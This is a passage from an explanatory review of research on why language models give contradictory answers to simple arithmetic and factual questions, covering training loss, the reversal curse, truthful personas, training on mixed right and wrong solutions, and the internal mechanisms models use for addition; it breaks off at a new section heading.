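# How consistent language models are on simple facts of arithmetic and logic

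## What consistency means and how a language model learns to answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, each time predicting what would come next in writing of that kind. Such programs answer most easy questions of arithmetic and logic correctly, but they sometimes give two answers to the same question that cannot both be true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, "How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?" in ten trials. It sometimes answered 2 and sometimes 3. Both answers are wrong, because the right answer is 1, and they also contradict each other, which is a separate fault.

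How a language model reads, writes and learns determines whether predicting text gives it one coherent grasp of simple facts or only a collection of habits that mostly agree.

### From a prompt to an answer

Software cuts text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or groups of digits, and the model receives these tokens instead of individual letters. DEEPSEEK becomes D, EEP, SEE and K, so counting its letters requires information about how each token is spelled. Model families also split numbers differently. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that the Qwen models and early versions of Llama use one token per digit, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open-weight GPT models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits.

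To write each new token, the network runs once over the whole text so far, which is called a forward pass, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then usually picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text before the next pass. Because sampling is random, the same prompt (the text the user supplies) can lead to different answers. This variation largely disappears if an operator sets the software to take the most probable token every time.

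Token size determines how much a model must compute in a single forward pass. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains that for a three-digit sum such as 347+231, a model with multi-digit tokens must compute the full answer in one pass, while a model with single-digit tokens needs to compute only the next digit and can leave the others to later passes.

A model can also get more passes by writing out intermediate steps before the final answer, which is called visible reasoning or chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason this way, spelled the name out letter by letter in the test by Kalai and colleagues and arrived at one D. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that eight leading models, tested on nine numerical tasks, relied heavily on long written reasoning to solve calculations.

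The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the network on a huge body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue adjusting the parameters so that the model imitates example answers. In training by reward, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

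### What the loss measures

The quantity that pretraining reduces is the loss. For a given text it is

loss = − Σ log p(token | earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the text. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing. A token to which it gave a probability near 0 adds a great deal.

Suppose that "2+2=" occurs in 100 training texts, followed by 4 in 98 of them and by 5 in the other two (perhaps a typing error and a quotation from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*). If the model gives 5 the probability q and 4 the probability 1 − q, these texts add −98 log(1 − q) − 2 log q to the loss. This is smallest when 98/(1 − q) = 2/q, so q = 0.02, and the loss on these texts is 9.8 using natural logarithms. A model that gave 5 a probability of 0.001 would be closer to the truth about arithmetic, but its loss on these texts would be higher, at 13.9, and at q = 0 the loss would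 be infinite.

So the model with the lowest loss gives the wrong answer a probability of 2%, because that is its share of the texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls this kind of loss a coverage metric, because a low value requires the model to cover as much as possible of what occurs in the data. Kalai and colleagues note that models fresh from pretraining may replicate the factual errors in their training text. If the model in the example is sampled twice, the two answers differ about 4% of the time (2 × 0.98 × 0.02). Real models can also use the preceding text, which usually indicates whether "2+2=" is in a textbook or a novel, and a good predictor will give 5 a much lower probability in a textbook. This lowers the error rate where accuracy matters, but it also means that a model minimizes its loss by letting its answer depend on context.

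No term in the formula compares the answers to different prompts. "12+35=" and "35+12=" each add their own terms, and no other term grows when the two answers disagree. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that supervised fine-tuning and reward training both lack such a comparison because they score each output separately. They propose adding a function that takes several prompts with their answers and returns a lower value when the answers conflict. They concede that consistency may emerge without this function, given enough scale, if the data have the right regularities, the model is expressive enough and the training examples cover enough cases.

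There is reason to expect some of this. The model processes both prompts with the same parameters, so an adjustment that improves the answer to one will generally affect the answer to the other. Whether the other answer also improves depends on how the model handles the two prompts internally.

### One rule or many partial ones

The optimistic view is that a network with limited room should learn a rule for addition, because a rule takes less room than a table of answers, and that its answers would then be consistent. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A table needs a separate entry for each, while a rule for all of them (add the units, carry if necessary, add the tens) takes a few lines and treats 12+35 and 35+12 alike.

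In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and estimated that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. In an addition table for numbers from 0 to 99, each entry has 199 possible values and takes about 7.6 bits, so the whole table takes about 76,000 bits, or 21,000 parameters. That is a tiny share of a model with billions of parameters, although the model also has to use them for what it learns from trillions of tokens of other text. At the same rate, a table for all pairs of numbers of up to six digits would need almost six trillion parameters. Saving space is therefore a much stronger reason to expect a model to learn a general method for large sums than for small ones.

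But a network can learn a rule in training even when it has enough capacity to memorise the answers instead. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small networks on division in modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a prime as hours do on a clock. They trained the networks on half of all possible problems and tested them on the other half. Some of the smaller networks solved the unseen problems without delay, even though their estimated capacity was more than enough to memorise the training half. Many larger ones memorised first and solved the unseen problems only later, a pattern known as grokking. According to Song and Ye, larger networks memorise faster, so past a certain size they tend to memorise the answers before they learn the rule.

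The pessimistic view is that a model can predict very well without one coherent rule. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a domain's rules amount to a finite set of states and moves, a model that is exactly right about the permitted next tokens in every situation has recovered those rules. Being almost exactly right does not guarantee this. In the paper's example game, players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A predictor that always gives every column the same probability is right about the legal moves in more than 99% of positions, but it contains no information about the board.

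Their main experiment used taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) repeated it with longer training. The most probable turn under their standard next-token model was legal in 100% of cases. They then gave the model pairs of routes that reached the same intersection by different streets and had the same destination. The streets already taken should not affect the rest of the route, but the model produced identical continuations in only 65% of cases. Some of the differing continuations may have been legal alternatives, so the other 35% are not necessarily all errors. But when the researchers forced frequent detours on the model, it completed only 85% of trips validly, compared with 97% without detours, which suggests that its map had gaps.

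In arithmetic, a network might similarly have one procedure for bare sums and another for sums in a story about apples. The two would agree on common cases, where training corrects both, but they could disagree in rare contexts, which contribute almost nothing to the loss. We can't tell from the modular division or taxi route networks whether large language models are like this, because those networks were trained on a single kind of sequence, while a language model is also trained on textbooks that state the rules outright.

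### Accuracy, consistency and kinds of contradiction

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, scoring each question separately. A set of answers is consistent if they can all be true together, whether or not they are actually true. A model that names Lyon as the capital of France and answers "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital is consistent on those two questions and wrong on both. It is harder to stay consistent while giving wrong answers in arithmetic. The answers 7+5=13, 5+7=13 and 13−5=7 respect the rules that order does not matter in addition and that subtraction undoes addition, but if the model also answers 7+6=13, its answers imply that 5 equals 6. A test of consistency in arithmetic always covers particular rules and a limited group of questions.

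Not every paper distinguishes consistency from accuracy. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) separates agreement among answers from agreement with reality, and acknowledges that its repair methods mainly achieve the former. *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey of model errors by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), calls a model consistent if every response is correct, so consistency there means perfect accuracy.

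Contradictions can arise in four places, and they call for different tests.

The most familiar kind of consistency is between prompts that change a question's wording or the text around it but not its meaning. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, placed irrelevant sentences in front of questions, such as a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before a subtraction problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Answers that shifted less were more often right. On simple word problems, this stability separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among repeated answers to the unchanged question scored 0.861. Consistency between prompts also includes whether a model, asked later to judge its own answer, agrees with it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures consistency by how often it does.

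Repeated samples can contradict each other even when the question's wording stays the same, as with the answers 2 and 3 for DEEPSEEK. These contradictions show that the model spreads its probability over incompatible answers. Agreement between samples does not show that an answer is correct, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

A model can also contradict itself within one text. *Beg to Differ* (2025) catalogues reasoning faults, including reasoning that states conflicting facts and reasoning that ends on two answer options without preferring either. These should be the easiest contradictions to avoid, because the model has the earlier statement in its input when it writes the later one. Stronger models produced fewer of these contradictions in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023), and GPT-4 produced the fewest.

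The last place to look for inconsistency is between a model's internal state and its output. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations (the numbers passing between its layers) and tests what information they hold. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on three-digit sums, using a set balanced between sums it got right and sums it got wrong. In the deeper layers, their probes recovered the correct first digit with over 90% accuracy, whether or not the model went on to write it. The two numbers to be added were readable at layer 5, but the correct result became readable only much deeper in the network, which suggests that the probes were not doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues conclude that the activations hold partial, noisy information about the answer,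 which the model fails to turn fully into output. This is a weaker kind of contradiction than two conflicting written answers, because activations are not statements.

### How accuracy limits contradiction

Suppose a test has groups of five linked questions, and a model gets each question right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all five right in 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the groups. If its errors always fall in the same groups, it gets all five right in 95% of them. If no group contains more than one error, the model misses each of the five questions in a different 5% of the groups, so it gets all five right in 75%. In general, with n questions per group and accuracy a on each question, the share of fully correct groups is at most a and at least 1 − n(1 − a), or zero if that is negative.

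This share is called family consistency, but it measures joint correctness. A fully correct group is always consistent, but a group with wrong answers can be consistent too. The answers to two yes-or-no questions with the same meaning conflict if and only if exactly one of them is wrong. At 95% accuracy on each question, that happens 9.5% of the time if errors are independent, and between 0% and 10% of the time in general.

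Contradictions must therefore become rare as accuracy approaches 100%. If a model answers 99.9% of questions correctly, at least 99.5% of the groups of five are fully correct. This holds only if accuracy is measured across every wording in the group. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got every question right in only 60.3% of the families, so most of its errors must have been on the reworded versions.

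### Whether models have beliefs

Many papers describe a model's stable answers as its "beliefs". *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioural definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a statement if it consistently outputs that statement, or text that fits with it, when asked directly. There is some evidence that attributing beliefs to models helps predict their responses. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models for 16 different judgements and decisions about each uncertain case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. A single number inferred from some of a model's responses predicted the others well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones.

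Other authors avoid the word "belief" or set stricter conditions for using it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants for the sake of argument that models have internal states that represent the world, but questions whether any of these are beliefs, meaning states that count as defective if they are false. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. By these criteria, frequent contradictions on a subject are evidence against the model having any beliefs about it.

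## Training on sums that are right and wrong, and on facts stated in one direction

A model with the lowest possible next-token loss reproduces the mixture of right and wrong answers in its training text. Real models trained on messy text tend to favour the right answer more than its share of the text would predict, and there is no agreed explanation. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, looked for an explanation by training small networks from scratch on text with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that any preference for right answers could not come from their frequency.

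### Half the solutions wrong

The main corpus has 5,000 problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. For example, if the problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, the correct solution ends in 2x + 15, while a wrong one might have an error in the last step and end in 2x + 11. In one version of the corpus, the errors are random, like this one. In the other, the errors in each type of problem follow a single false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

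The usual test pairs the correct solution with one wrong solution and counts how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. When an error can take several forms, a score above 50% doesn't show that the model prefers correct solutions. If a problem has N possible wrong solutions, a model that only copies frequencies can't predict which error will appear, so it gives the correct string a probability of 0.5 and each wrong string 0.5/N. In the main corpus N averages 12, so each wrong string gets about 4%. The correct string wins every comparison, even though the wrong solutions together have the same probability as the correct one.

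Krestnikov's remedy is to list every wrong string that the error generator can produce and add up their probabilities:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(false string)]

For the copying model, this share is 0.5 / (0.5 + N × 0.5/N) = 0.5, whatever N is. A share clearly above 50% therefore means the model favours the correct solution more than its frequency would explain. A share below 50% is harder to interpret, because a model that can't do the mathematics also spreads probability over wrong strings.

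The results for the four network sizes, in per cent, were:

| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise comparisons won | Random errors: share of correct solution | One false rule: share of correct solution | One false rule: share, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
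| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

When the errors were random, the largest network gave the correct solution a probability of 59.0%, nine points more than its frequency in the training data. On the pairwise test, the advantage was 37 points. Networks with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no preference for the correct solution on this corpus, even though their pairwise scores were already high.

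The very low shares of the smallest networks partly reflect an inability to do the arithmetic, and don't mean that these networks preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained networks on similar arithmetic with no false solutions, the largest gave the correct answer 99.7% of the probability, but the smallest gave it only 64.1%. The size at which the preference for correct answers appears also depends on the corpus. In a second corpus, where each problem appeared either solved correctly or solved wrongly, the share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

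Against a single false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any size. The shares of 43.5 to 48.8% look like a slight preference for the false rule, but the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length the shares move closer to 50%. When Krestnikov made the false rule more common than the true one, the smallest network followed the majority. With 60% of solutions false it favoured the false one in 72% of pairs, and with 80% false it did so in 90%. (The pairwise test is fair here, because the rule produces only one wrong string.)

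A network that gives two incompatible rules equal probability will contradict itself in half of pairs of samples. Always taking the most probable token helps much more against random errors than against a false rule. With random errors, for example, the correct solution might have 30% of the probability and ten wrong ones 7% each, so the correct one is still the most probable. When Krestnikov had the largest networks write solutions this way, the one trained on random errors solved 52.8% of 500 test problems, and the one trained on false rules solved 35.5%. None of the networks solved a multi-step arithmetic problem, so all the solved problems were in algebra and calculus.

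### Which errors a network learns

Earlier drafts of Krestnikov's paper explained the preference by compression. Predicting text well amounts to describing it briefly, so a network should favour a short true rule over errors that take many words to describe. The current version no longer presents this as a finding, because neither experiment meant to support it does so under the corrected measure.

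One of them used several false rules for each type of problem and picked among them at random. The smallest network's pairwise score jumped from 47% with one rule to 79% with two, and reached 90% with ten. The correct solution's share was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. So the jump came entirely from splitting the probability of false solutions among more strings.

The other experiment used a rule that takes the product a × b and adds a number from a fixed table. A longer table makes the rule longer to describe, so the preference for the truth should grow with the table's length. But at 86 million parameters, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for tables with 1, 4, 16 and 64 entries.

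The first of those figures is an exception to the main result. A table with one entry is a single consistent false rule (always add the same number to the product), yet networks of every size assigned more than half of the probability to the correct solution, and the smallest assigned it 62.6%. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that networks accept every consistent false rule as readily as the true one. This rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, which may help explain the exception, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

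A further experiment suggests that the correct answer's share depends on whether the network can predict the error. Krestnikov trained larger networks, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and kept the same set of possible wrong answers, about 17 or 18 per problem, varying only how the wrong answer was chosen. When the choice was random, the correct answer's share was between 54.5% and 56.8%. When it depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, which a network can learn to look up, the share was between 43.1% and 44.7%. Choices that depended on two or three last digits, which are harder to learn, gave shares just below 50%.

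This probably doesn't mean that a network can come to favour false answers. When compared only with the wrong answer used in the corpus, the correct answer still got 65.1% of the probability at 474 million parameters. Together, these averages put roughly 43% of the probability on the correct answer, a little under a quarter on the wrong answer used in the corpus and about a third on the other wrong answers. A network that had fully learned the pattern would put nothing on those others. The low share may therefore only mean that the network is less certain of the answer, and Krestnikov concedes that the saved results can't settle this.

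### What this implies for large models

These networks show that the next-token loss need not favour true arithmetic over false arithmetic that is equally common and equally regular. The result held for most of the false rules tested and in models of up to 3 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one tiny network.

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and the experiments can't show how often a large language model follows false rules. Fewer than half of the sums on the internet are wrong, and few writers apply an invented rule consistently. Large models also learn from textbooks and from further training on correct answers. Even the size of the preference against random errors may depend on the network's design. A Qwen3-type network with 418 million parameters gave the correct answer 56.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for an older GPT-2-type network with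 413 million.

The finding most likely to carry over is that random and systematic errors have different effects. Typing mistakes in sums are spread over many wrong answers and mostly cancel out. But a model can learn a mistake that many people make in the same way, such as expanding (a + b)² to a² + b², so the frequency of such mistakes matters much more.

### Knowing who is writing

Krestnikov's corpus contains no clues about who wrote each solution. Real text usually contains such clues, and an earlier explanation of why models favour true answers relies on them. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that sources which are right about one subject tend to be right about others and to write in similar ways. A model can then learn to recognise this group, which they call a truthful persona, and write as its members would.

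The researchers tested this with invented arithmetic. Each line of training text was a symbol for its author followed by an equation. Each of the four operators had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. Truthful authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful authors at most 20%. The researchers then added new authors who used only three of the operators, and tested how a small four-layer network would complete these authors' equations with the fourth.

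When the other authors included a group who were truthful on every operator, the network mostly gave true answers on the fourth operator for a new author who had been truthful on the first three, and false answers for one who had been untruthful. When the other authors were each truthful on a different selection of operators, the network gave false answers even for the most truthful new author, because the most similar author in the training text had been wrong about the fourth operator.

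Joshi and colleagues also trained probes on the network's last layer, just before it wrote an answer. Regardless of the author, the probes recovered the true answer in 92 to 100% of cases and the false one in 79 to 96%. They did far worse at recovering the answer to an unrelated operation, so the network was not computing the answer to every operation. It seems to have worked out both the true and false answers and then selected one according to the author.

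If large models work like this, a model may contain two contradictory answers to the same sum, with the surrounding text determining which one it gives. Some contradictions would then be easy to fix, because further training would only have to change which answer the model gives. Some evidence from outside arithmetic supports this. Fine-tuning Alpaca, an early chat model, on truthful answers to questions about popular misconceptions raised its rate of truthful answers to questions about other, unrelated misconceptions from 39% to 74%.

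The two explanations are compatible, because Krestnikov's applies when nothing identifies the source and the other applies when something does. But truth itself has no special role in either. Joshi and colleagues assigned the "true" meanings at random, so the network could only learn which authors agreed with one another. Their set-up also helped the network, because a symbol identified the author of each line, the true and false answers were equally easy to compute on average, and truthful authors agreed about nearly everything.

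### Why "A is B" does not teach "B is A"

A model can also give conflicting answers when its training text contains no errors. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. When the description came first in training, the model named the right person for 96.7% of the descriptions, but given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model produced the right description for 50.0% of the names, but given the description, it never produced the right name, which was no more probable than a random one. Adding other facts stated in both orders made no difference, nor did using a larger model.

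GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. The model could easily reverse a statement that was in the prompt, so the difficulty lay in recalling facts from training.

Only some of these failures are contradictions. A model contradicts itself if it correctly describes Hawthorne as the composer and then names someone else. If it answers that it doesn't know, its answers are consistent but incomplete.

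Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed a model so simple that its training can be followed by hand. Every text is two tokens long. In the simplest case, the model is a table of weights W, with a row for each possible first token and a column for each possible second token. The probability that B follows A is

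p(B | A) = exp(W_AB) / Σ exp(W_Av),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The loss on the text "A B" is −log p(B | A). Its slope is −(1 − p(B | A)) with respect to W_AB, and p(v | A) with respect to every other weight W_Av in row A. No weight from row B appears in the loss, so the slope there is zero. A training step therefore raises W_AB, lowers the rest of row A and leaves row B as it was. But the probability that A follows B is

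p(A | B) = exp(W_BA) / Σ exp(W_Bv),

and this depends only on row B.

Suppose there are four tokens and all weights start at zero, so every probability is 0.25. A training step of size 1 adds 0.75 to W_AB and subtracts 0.25 from the other three weights in row A. This raises p(B | A) to 0.48, and further steps bring it close to 1. p(A | B) stays at exactly 0.25 throughout.

This is consistent with Bayes' rule, which relates the probability that B follows A to the probability that A came *before* B. The model computes a different probability, that A comes *next* after B. If the training text never has the tokens in that order, a low probability is a good prediction of the text, even if the model then fails to answer a question about the fact.

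Real networks represent each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and use the same weights for all tokens rather than a separate weight for each pair. Zhu and colleagues proved that, despite this sharing, the loss on the reversed pair stays high when the embeddings are fixed, random and long enough, even if training includes every other pair in both orders. They reached a similar conclusion for one-layer transformers, under simplifying assumptions.

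### When the effect disappears

A loss that treated both directions alike would remove the problem, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it would also teach a model "tall is John" from "John is tall". A sensible remedy must reverse the relation as well as the names. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines success as predicting A from B under the inverse relation, so a model that learns "Alice's husband is Bob" should also learn "Bob's wife is Alice".

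The most direct remedy is to train on text that states each fact in both orders. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), this made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions. The same experiments indicate that the models had learned inverse relations and failed only because of the order of the text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had earlier produced the second order automatically in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), by also training on each text backwards with names kept intact.

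Another approach changes what the model has to predict. In masked training, the software hides some tokens and the model fills them in, so it sometimes has to predict the start of a sentence from its end. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this on new facts, most of them invented. On a set of fictional celebrities, a masked model answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly, and a standard model fine-tuned with masked copies of the text answered 45.0%. Ordinary next-token training produced almost no correct answers.

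When the researchers never hid the first name in a fact, neither model had to predict it from the rest, and accuracy fell to 0%. The networks' activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe found no common step that led from one to the other. The models may have learned each fact twice instead of learning that the two statements are equivalent, although a linear probe would miss a more complicated connection.

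Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens in any order, get similar training by design. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), this weakens the asymmetry but does not eliminate it.

Two recent papers found that, in favourable conditions, ordinary next-token training can teach a model to reverse facts it has seen in only one direction. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, gave each person or thing a single learnable embedding instead of a name made of several tokens. They trained standard transformers on many facts in both directions and on others in one direction only. The models ranked the correct answers to the missing reversals at or near the top, with an average score between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means that the correct answer always came first. This doesn't conflict with the proof by Zhu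 and colleagues, which assumes fixed embeddings. The models again had trouble with reversals when names consisted of two tokens that other names shared. Wang and Sun suggest that a transformer then represents the same person differently as the subject of a sentence and as its answer, and that learning about one person disturbs what it has learned about others with similar names.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about 100 invented married couples and tested the effect of adding sentences that seem to contain no information. When trained only on "Alice's husband is Bob", the model could not name Bob's wife. When they added "The name of Bob is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", it got about half of the reversed questions right. Much of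 the improvement came from the second sentence, which comes close to stating the reversed fact. When they replaced it with "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts and often answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy also depended on the length of the names. It was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long.

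In large models, the gap between recalling a well-documented fact in its original direction and in reverse has become fairly small. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted only facts that a model could reproduce when given the original passage up to that point. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 got 82.9% of these right in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning first cut the gap from nine points to two. On multiple-choice questions, no model did worse on reversed facts.

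Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But the multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. If a model is asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and Oasis is one of the options, it can recall where Oasis first played and check whether that matches. When reasoning, it can similarly propose bands and check each one. A model could therefore do well on both tests even if it had stored the fact in only one direction.

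## How a model adds two small numbers

A language model can work out a sum, but it has to memorise facts such as who a celebrity's parents are. Researchers have come closest to seeing how a model arrives at an answer by studying small sums. They mostly study models that have a single token for every number up to several hundred. Such a model reads "226−68=" as four tokens and has to produce the whole answer, 158, in one forward pass.

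In each layer of these networks, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a block of more than ten thousand neurons processes the information at each token separately. A neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the network's running state in proportion to that number. After the last layer, the network uses the state at the final token to give every word and number in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The word or number with the highest logit gets the highest probability. A neuron can therefore make an answer more likely by raising that answer's logit.

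### Many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, concentrating on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They first used activation patching to find which components matter. They saved the network's activations on one sum, ran the network on another, and replaced one component's activations with the saved ones. If the output moved towards the first sum's answer, that component mattered. They found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the "=" token, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. These parts alone accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

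Each operation (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division) needed only about 200 of the neurons in each layer, or 1.5%. When the researchers plotted the activation of these neurons for every pair of numbers, they saw simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of one input, such as whether the first number was even, and passed that information to later layers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern of this kind, although it accepted fairly loose matches.

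No single rule gives the answer, but the model adds the scores from all the rules. As a simple made-up example, suppose three rules apply to 226−68: the result is between 150 and 180, it is between 140 and 160, and it ends in 8. If each rule adds 2 to the score of every number that satisfies it, 158 gets 6 and no other number gets more than 4. That difference of 2 makes 158 at least seven times as probable as any other number (e² ≈ 7.4), and further rules would increase the difference.

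To test whether the model depends on such rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on the problems the rule covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and it fell less on other problems. It didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. They then used the numbers in each problem to predict which neurons the model would rely on, and switched those off. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

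When the model got a problem wrong, the applicable neurons gave the correct answer a little less total support than when it got one right, even though there were slightly more of them. Some rules also have gaps. For example, a neuron for even first numbers might respond to most of them but not to 226. A model that works this way could get one sum right and a nearby one wrong for no reason that a person would recognise.

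Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table. They also examined versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different points in its training. The heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

One weakness of this evidence is that the researchers chose the categories by looking at the patterns. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 looks the same whether it is an isolated trick or part of a systematic procedure.

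### Rotation on several circles

A systematic procedure is what Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose. They started from the way models represent numbers. When they ran GPT-J, an open model from 2021, on the numbers from 0 to 360, its activations contained waves that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100 there was also a component that grew steadily. They describe the representation of a number a as a mixture of nine quantities:

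a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a circle, and counting upwards goes round that circle once every T numbers. The position on the circle with period 10 depends only on the number's last digit, and the position on the circle with period 2 depends only on whether the number is even. Circular movement combined with steady growth traces out a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

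To add two numbers on a circle, one adds their angles. A network that holds only sines and cosines could do this with the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

Take 36+59 on the circle with period 10, where each step is 36°. The last digit 6 puts 36 at 216°, and the last digit 9 puts 59 at 324°. The cosine of the sum is (−0.809)(0.809) − (−0.588)(−0.588) = −1, and its sine is (−0.588)(0.809) + (−0.809)(−0.588) = 0. These are the coordinates of 180°, which is the position of 5, so the answer ends in 5. The other circles give further information:

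| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The steadily growing component distinguishes 95 from 195. With it, the circle with period 100 would be enough if the network could read angles exactly. But neighbouring numbers such as 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on that circle, so a small error would give a wrong answer. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle with period 2, so the shorter periods help rule out nearby wrong answers. This method needs no separate step for carrying, because the circle with period 100 includes the tens.

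Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations. Inserting the right number's full activations raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Inserting a reconstruction from the nine quantities raised it by 7.21, and a general-purpose summary of the activations, also nine quantities long, raised it by 6.13. The helix thus captures most of the information about a number that GPT-J uses when adding.

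In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

The identities show how a network could rotate one number by another, but the researchers could not isolate this intermediate calculation in GPT-J. They say rotation may be only one of several methods, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix of the sum had less influence on the answer. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the models probably use something else as well for these tasks.

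### One adder for numbers, months and hours

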